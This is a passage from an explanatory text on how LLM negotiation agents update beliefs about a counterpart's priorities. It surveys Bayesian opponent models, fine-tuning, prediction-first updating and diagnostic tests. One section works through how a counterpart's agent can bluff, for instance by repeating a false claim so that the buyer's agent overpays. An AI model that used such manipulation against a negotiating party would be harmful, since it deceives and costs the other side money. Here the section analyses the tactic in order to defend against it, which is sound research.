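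*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the gap: models lack the ability to reason about others, they have it but don't use it unprompted, or they represent the other party's beliefs without connecting them to their choice of action. The textbook finds some support for the second, because models do better when instructed to predict the partner's move before choosing their own. They may use the ability only when the situation looks like a theory-of-mind test. But a lack of prompting can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3 went wrong even with the partner's move in its prompt.

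According to van Duijn and colleagues, the decisive experiment would alter a model's internal beliefs about another player during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game, without asking the model what that player thinks. They know of nobody who has done this. The steering experiment in the matrix games comes close, because the researchers asked the models only for their next move. But the opponents followed fixed strategies, so the models never had to consider what the other player believed about them.

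## Ways to make an agent revise its picture of the other side

Researchers have proposed remedies for each of the faults that can keep an agent from revising an early inference. They have tested most of these remedies only on tasks that involve no other party, and a remedy for one fault may not help with another.

| Fault | Remedy | Tested in negotiation? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak updating | Calculate the probabilities outside the language model | Yes |
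| Weak updating | Train the model to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant | No, flight recommendations |
| Overlooking evidence against an expectation | Predict, compare, then update | No, simulated households and science tasks |
| Reliance on earlier interpretations | Find the misread turn and repair it | No, guessing games and booking dialogues |
| Reliance on one's own earlier replies | Train the model to answer as if it had read everything at once | No, mostly maths problems |
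| Evidence lost in summaries | Link conclusions to stored evidence | No, mainly software repair |
| Beliefs that don't reach offers | Require a trade plan before each offer | Yes, with no clear benefit |

### Calculating the probabilities outside the model

A designer can have an ordinary program, instead of the language model, update the agent's view of the counterpart. The program stores a probability for each hypothesis about the counterpart and applies Bayes' rule after every offer. It doesn't give evidence less weight for arriving late or use the agent's earlier remarks in the calculation.

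Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, developed a method of this kind long before language models could negotiate. Each of its hypotheses ranks the terms by their importance to the counterpart. It also gives each term a simple shape: more is better, less is better, or some value in between is best. The program turns the ranking into weights:

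weight of a term = 2 × rank / (n × (n + 1))

Here n is the number of terms, and the most important term has rank n. With two terms, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

To learn from an offer, the program also needs to guess how much the offer is worth to the counterpart. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the counterpart opens with its ideal deal, worth 1, and gives up 0.05 with each further offer. The expected value of offer t after the opening is therefore 1 − 0.05t. A hypothesis gains probability when the value it assigns to the offer is close to this expected value:

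likelihood ∝ exp(−(value under the hypothesis − expected value)² / 2σ²)

The spread, σ, represents the program's uncertainty about the counterpart's tactics. After each offer, the program multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the supplier example, what the program learns depends heavily on the assumed concession. The supplier's fourth offer after the opening, $102 and day 60, would be worth 0.73 to a price-first supplier and 0.87 to a delivery-first one. The expected value is 0.80, halfway between the two. The expected values for the three offers before it also fall halfway, so the program learns nothing about the supplier's priorities from any of the four. The table starts from the 80% that the opening message justified and uses a spread of 0.1.

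| Assumed concession per offer | What the four offers indicate | Probability of "price first" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 to 1 for delivery | 17% |
| 0.05 | Nothing | 80% |
| 0.08 | 20 to 1 for price | 99% |

The supplier actually concedes 0.02 per offer. A program that assumes 0.08 assigns almost all its probability to the wrong answer, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. If it also halves the spread, the offers favour price by about 160,000 to 1. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that being too certain of the counterpart's tactics can produce incorrect results.

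A $2 price cut is a large concession from a price-first supplier and a small one from a delivery-first supplier, so the formula can't distinguish a price-first supplier that concedes quickly from a delivery-first one that concedes slowly. It also doesn't use the best clue, which is that the supplier kept cutting the price but never moved the date. The counting rule that Kuru and colleagues tested does. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita argue that most existing methods don't work across many kinds of opponents because they make strong assumptions about concessions, and they propose a Bayesian model with a more general assumption.

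The method did well in Hindriks and Tykhonov's own tests. In one test, with four terms and 810,000 possible contracts, an agent using the method scored 0.83 as the dealer, compared with 0.78 for an agent that treated all terms as equally important to its opponent and 0.64 for one that considered only its own preferences. But every agent faced the same type of opponent, and the researchers left assessing the accuracy of the learned preferences to later work.

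Their agent also had a fixed rule for turning beliefs into offers, which guards against the belief-action gap. Among deals worth the same to its own side, it proposed the one it expected the counterpart to value most. For example, the pump maker would score 0.72 with either $92 and day 60 or $97 and day 30. A price-first supplier with the weights used earlier, 0.8 and 0.2, would score 0.28 with both contracts, while a delivery-first supplier would score 0.82 with $92 and day 60 but only 0.07 with $97 and day 30. An agent following the rule would therefore propose $92 and day 60 if it had even slight doubt that the supplier put price first.

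### Adding the words to the calculation

Konishi and colleagues extended this method to messages. A language model reads each message and identifies what it refers to and whether the speaker favours or opposes it. The program assumes that the probability of a party naming a term as important equals that term's share of the total weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a message naming price has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, the same as in the worked example. The program multiplies the message's likelihood by that of the offer that came with it.

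Six agents running on GPT-4.1 negotiated the construction of a sports facility for up to 24 rounds. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties. The researchers ran each method 500 times. The table shows the results when all six agents used the same method.

| How the agents estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed, including both with a veto |
|---|---|---|
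| Bayesian, from messages and offers | 62% | 89% |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 56% | 92% |
| No separate estimate | 37% | 76% |
| Language model's own numerical estimate | 32% | 69% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary agents came from the Bayesian calculation. Adding messages raised full agreement by another six points but slightly lowered the rate of partial agreement. The language model's own estimates had nearly the same average error as the combined method's (163 against 159), yet agents that used them reached full agreement about half as often. The error figures cover only the lead party's estimates, so they can't fully explain the difference. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did better partly because its errors were spread more evenly across the other parties.

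These experiments come closer to the full problem than tests of any other remedy, but they don't measure revision, because nobody planted a misleading first message or checked how quickly the agents stopped relying on it. The calculation also treats preferences as fixed and counts every repeated message as new evidence. A designer could instead allow a small chance that preferences change at each turn, and have the language model mark repeated messages.

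### Training a model to update

Qiu and colleagues tried to improve the model's own updating on the flight task. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones, and another copy on the flights that users actually chose. Gemma 2 was near chance on this task before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the copy trained on users' choices agreed with the assistant 69% of the time.

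Imitating a fallible assistant works better than learning the right answers, likely because the right answer early in a conversation depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. The assistant's recommendation is the best guess from the available evidence, so the model learns from it how to use that evidence.

To find out where the remaining errors came from, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each model's beliefs about the user from its internal state and gave them to a program that calculated the best recommendation exactly. For the model trained on the Bayesian assistant, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%. The model therefore makes nearly the best use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs themselves. The researchers call this being "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". The model trained on correct answers improved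 from 69% to 78%, so it had useful beliefs that it didn't fully use.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed each model's beliefs directly by pushing its internal state towards a particular preference. They then checked whether its recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would have, and stayed the same when it wouldn't. The Bayesian-trained model got this right 77% of the time, averaged equally over the two kinds of case. The other model scored 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but its score rose to 61% when it received beliefs taken from the Bayesian-trained model. Training on the ideal assistant had apparently improved both the beliefs and the model's use of them.

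The flight task still lacks a counterpart with something to gain from misleading the model. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) point out in their survey, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, that systems for learning a user's preferences can assume that the user at least doesn't try to misrepresent them. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one of the user's choices with a random one, agreement with the ideal assistant did not change significantly, but three random choices lowered it. Bluffs are harder to handle than random choices because they all point in the direction that suits the other side. A designer could train on simulated suppliers that sometimes bluff, but the ideal assistant would then need a realistic estimate of how often they do.

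### Predicting before looking

An agent may also overlook evidence because it expects something else. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this "belief inertia" in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. One of the agents they studied, in a simulated household described in text, sees a knife on a table and then goes off to look for a knife.

Researchers collected 100 cases in which agents ignored what they had just observed, and tracked the agents' beliefs with yes-or-no questions. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", corrected for how it answered the same question without any history. Before their last action, the agents had almost no opinion. After the action, but before its result arrived, they held a strong and wrong expectation. The result changed this expectation only slightly. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the prompt, the agents'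 beliefs became correct and they succeeded more often.

Their remedy has three steps, which the agent writes out each turn:

1. Estimate what the last action should have led to.
2. Verify the estimate against what actually happened.
3. Update a short written description of the situation, which replaces most of the history.

The procedure raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the researchers changed only DeepSeek V3.2's prompt, and by 10.4 points when they trained small models to follow it. The gains were smallest, between 0.7 and 3.1 points, when DeepSeek already reasoned before each action. The three steps also worked better than asking the agent to reflect several times, reaching 49.8% compared with 46.3% while using fewer reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that reflection can leave an agent's old belief unchanged, while a stated prediction can turn out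 to be clearly wrong.

This argument requires the agent to predict the result before seeing it. But in the paper's formula, the new observation is already in the prompt when the agent writes its estimate, so the agent could adjust the "prediction" to fit. A negotiating agent should record its prediction before the counterpart replies.

A household agent can see that a knife is on the table, but a price cut is only weak evidence of how much a supplier cares about delivery. Recording the offer only as "expected" or "not expected" would lose the strength of that evidence. The buyer's agent could instead write two predictions before the offer arrives, for example that a price-first supplier would cut the price and keep the date 30% of the time and a delivery-first supplier would do so 60% of the time. If that offer then arrives, the agent has already committed to a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1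 in favor of a delivery-first supplier and can't easily explain the offer away. None of the studies described here tested this with a counterpart.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

When an agent notices that something is wrong, it still has to work out which of its conclusions to drop. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for this called Loci. It treats an assistant's understanding of a user as a list of notes, each ruling out some things the user might want. If the user rejects a proposal that fits every note, at least one note may be mistaken.

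Suppose an assistant has noted that a user wants a cheap hotel in the east with parking, and the user rejects the only hotel that fits. Three of the other four hotels contradict only the note about the east, and the fourth contradicts only the note about price. If all the notes were equally reliable and each of the four hotels were equally likely to be the right one, there would be a 75% chance that the note about the east was wrong. Loci generalises this calculation to several simultaneous mistakes. It gives each candidate a weight that shrinks with every note the candidate contradicts, then scores each note by the total probability of the candidates that note rules out.

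The software then leaves the notes alone if the highest score is low, checks the suspect note with the user if the score is moderate, and deletes the note if the score is high. In free-form guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average number of extra turns needed to reach the right answer by 46% to 79%, compared with the best alternative in each of four subjects. Starting over took about 42 extra turns on average, compared with 8 for Loci. Llama was worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes, and recovery took longer when Llama chose which notes to check.

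Deleting notes too readily can lengthen an exchange. With 200 bird species to choose from, always deleting the most suspicious note took an average of 217 extra turns, while the mixed policy took about 21. In booking dialogues, however, always deleting took the fewest extra turns, probably because the assistant could recover a lost requirement with one question.

Morosini and colleagues assume that the user has a fixed aim, and they acknowledge that without this assumption a rejection could mean the user's preferences had changed. A negotiating agent faces this problem and also has a less cooperative partner. The supplier's agent may reject a good offer in the hope of a better one, and it may lie when the buyer's agent checks a note with it. The record carries over most easily to negotiation. An agent that keeps "price first" as a separate note, with its source, can drop that conclusion without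 losing the supplier's offers.

### When the other side wants the agent to revise

All these remedies make an agent more responsive to what the other side does and writes, which a counterpart can exploit by faking its priorities. Konishi and colleagues leave deception and bluffing to later work, and the other experiments in this section tested agents with honest users or in non-adversarial environments.

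Suppose the buyer's agent has weighed the supplier's offers correctly and gives "price first" a probability of 20%. On the last day, the supplier's agent writes that price now matters most to the factory, and that its final offer is $100 and day 60. The buyer's agent can accept this or hold out for $92 and day 60. If the talks fail, it can buy motors elsewhere on terms worth 0.2. The table shows the buyer's score.

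| Buyer's agent | Supplier still puts delivery first | Supplier now puts price first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts $100 and day 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Holds out for $92 and day 60 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Holding out is the better choice as long as the probability of "price first" is below about 62%. If the buyer's agent takes the message at face value, with a ratio of 4 to 1, the probability rises from 20% to 50%, and the agent still holds out. If the supplier's agent repeats the claim and the buyer's agent counts it again, the probability rises to 80%. The buyer's agent then accepts, and the pump maker pays $4,000 more than it needed to.

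An agent that ignored the message would avoid this loss. But if another customer really had cancelled, the agent would lose a contract worth 0.40 and end up with 0.20. Stubbornness isn't safe against a manipulative counterpart either. Baarslag and colleagues note that an experienced opponent can exploit an agent that never adapts.

One reply is to give offers more weight than statements. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability setting that lowers the weight of a party's words when they don't fit its offers. But an offer is only risky to make if the other side might accept it. A delivery-first supplier could pretend to be flexible on the date by offering $110 and day 45, because that contract is worth only 0.1 to the buyer and the buyer's agent would almost certainly refuse it. An offer of $100 and day 30 is much better evidence of flexibility, because the buyer would score 0.6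 and might well accept, leaving a delivery-first supplier with 0.1. The buyer's agent should therefore consider how much the supplier would lose if the buyer accepted, and how likely the supplier thought that was.

The agent can also ask a question that the two kinds of supplier would answer differently. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have a language model propose several questions and choose the one with the highest expected information gain:

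information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the hypothesis were known

In a game of guessing a famous person, for example, asking whether the person is European has an expected information gain of 0.80 bits, because the candidates are evenly split and each has a clear answer. The gain is only 0.01 bits for asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, since the answer would be uncertain even if one knew who the person was. Choosing questions by expected information gain raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model for a question directly.

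The buyer's agent learns nothing by asking "Is price important to you?" if every supplier would say yes. It could instead offer a choice between two binding contracts, one at $97 with delivery on day 60 and the other at $103 with delivery on day 45. A delivery-first supplier would score 0.87 with the $97 contract and 0.53 with the $103 contract, while a price-first supplier would score 0.48 and 0.62. If the agent starts out considering the two types equally likely, and each type chooses the contract that suits it 90% of the time, the choice gives the agent 0.53 bits of information about the supplier's type. Asking the supplier to name its priority gives 0.28 bits if representatives answer correctly 80% of the time, and only 0.07 if there is also an even chance that they answer at random. A delivery-first supplier could still mislead the buyer by choosing the $103 contract, but this would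 lower its score by 0.34.

Choudhury and colleagues also discard any hypothesis that clearly conflicts with an earlier answer, because GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that the conversation had already ruled out. This works when people answer honestly. If the counterpart bluffs, a single false answer could eliminate the correct hypothesis, so a negotiating agent should lower a conflicting hypothesis's probability instead of discarding it.

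Finally, the agent can ask its principal, who may know the supplier from earlier business or be able to call the factory. The table gives an upper limit on the value of asking. At a 50% probability of "price first", holding out scores 0.46 on average. An agent that knew the truth would hold out only when that worked and average 0.56. The difference of 0.10 is worth $1,250 to the pump maker. At a probability of 5%, the same information would be worth only about $125. A principal with thousands of suppliers could therefore have its agents ask only when the belief is in doubt and the answer would change a large contract.

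### A test that separates the faults

A designer has to know which fault an agent has before choosing a remedy. An experimenter could find out by planting a contradiction at a known turn. Following a script, the supplier's agent opens by naming price, then makes several offers that a price-first and a delivery-first supplier would be equally likely to make. From turn 6, say, it makes four offers that are each twice as likely to come from a delivery-first supplier. The script draws each offer separately from probabilities stated in the buyer's prompt, so the four offers are independent evidence, and the probability of "price first" should fall from 80% to 20%.

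The experimenter then copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the agent for the probability of "price first" and a list of the supplier's offers. The original conversation continues without the question, so the agent's answer doesn't become part of the history it rereads.

In the original, the experimenter observes the next offer, and this has to happen when the old and new beliefs justify different actions. The choice between accepting $100 and day 60 and holding out for $92 would work if both kinds of supplier would make the same final offer and the prompt states what each would accept. An agent that has revised its belief to 20% should hold out, and one still at 80% should accept.

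The experimenter repeats the exchange with an altered history. One version replaces the agent's remarks about the supplier with neutral text of the same length. A second also removes the agent's offers, since they may reflect the old guess too. A third replaces the history up to the last contradictory offer with a summary.

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The belief is right but the offer fits the old belief | Belief-action gap |
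| The belief is outdated, but not when the agent's own turns are missing | Reliance on its own earlier output |
| The belief stays outdated without those turns, though the agent lists the supplier's offers correctly | Weak updating |
| The belief is outdated and the agent lists old offers as current | Interference from superseded information |
| The belief is right with the full history and outdated with the summary | Loss in the summary |

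An agent can have several of these faults at once, and a summary may improve the agent's belief by removing its old remarks. Moving the contradiction from turn 6 to turn 15 would show whether updating weakens as the exchange goes on. Moving the summary to just before the contradiction would show whether it makes the agent keep its old conclusion even when the agent can read the new offers in full.

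The test also needs exchanges in which the agent should mostly keep its view. In some, nothing contradicts that view. In others, the only contradiction is a single statement from a supplier's agent that is as likely as not to be bluffing. The probability of "price first" should then fall only from 80% to 68%, and an agent that lowers it to 20% gives the statement too much weight.

With separate exchanges for each version, the experimenter would need about 100 per version to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 60% and 40%.
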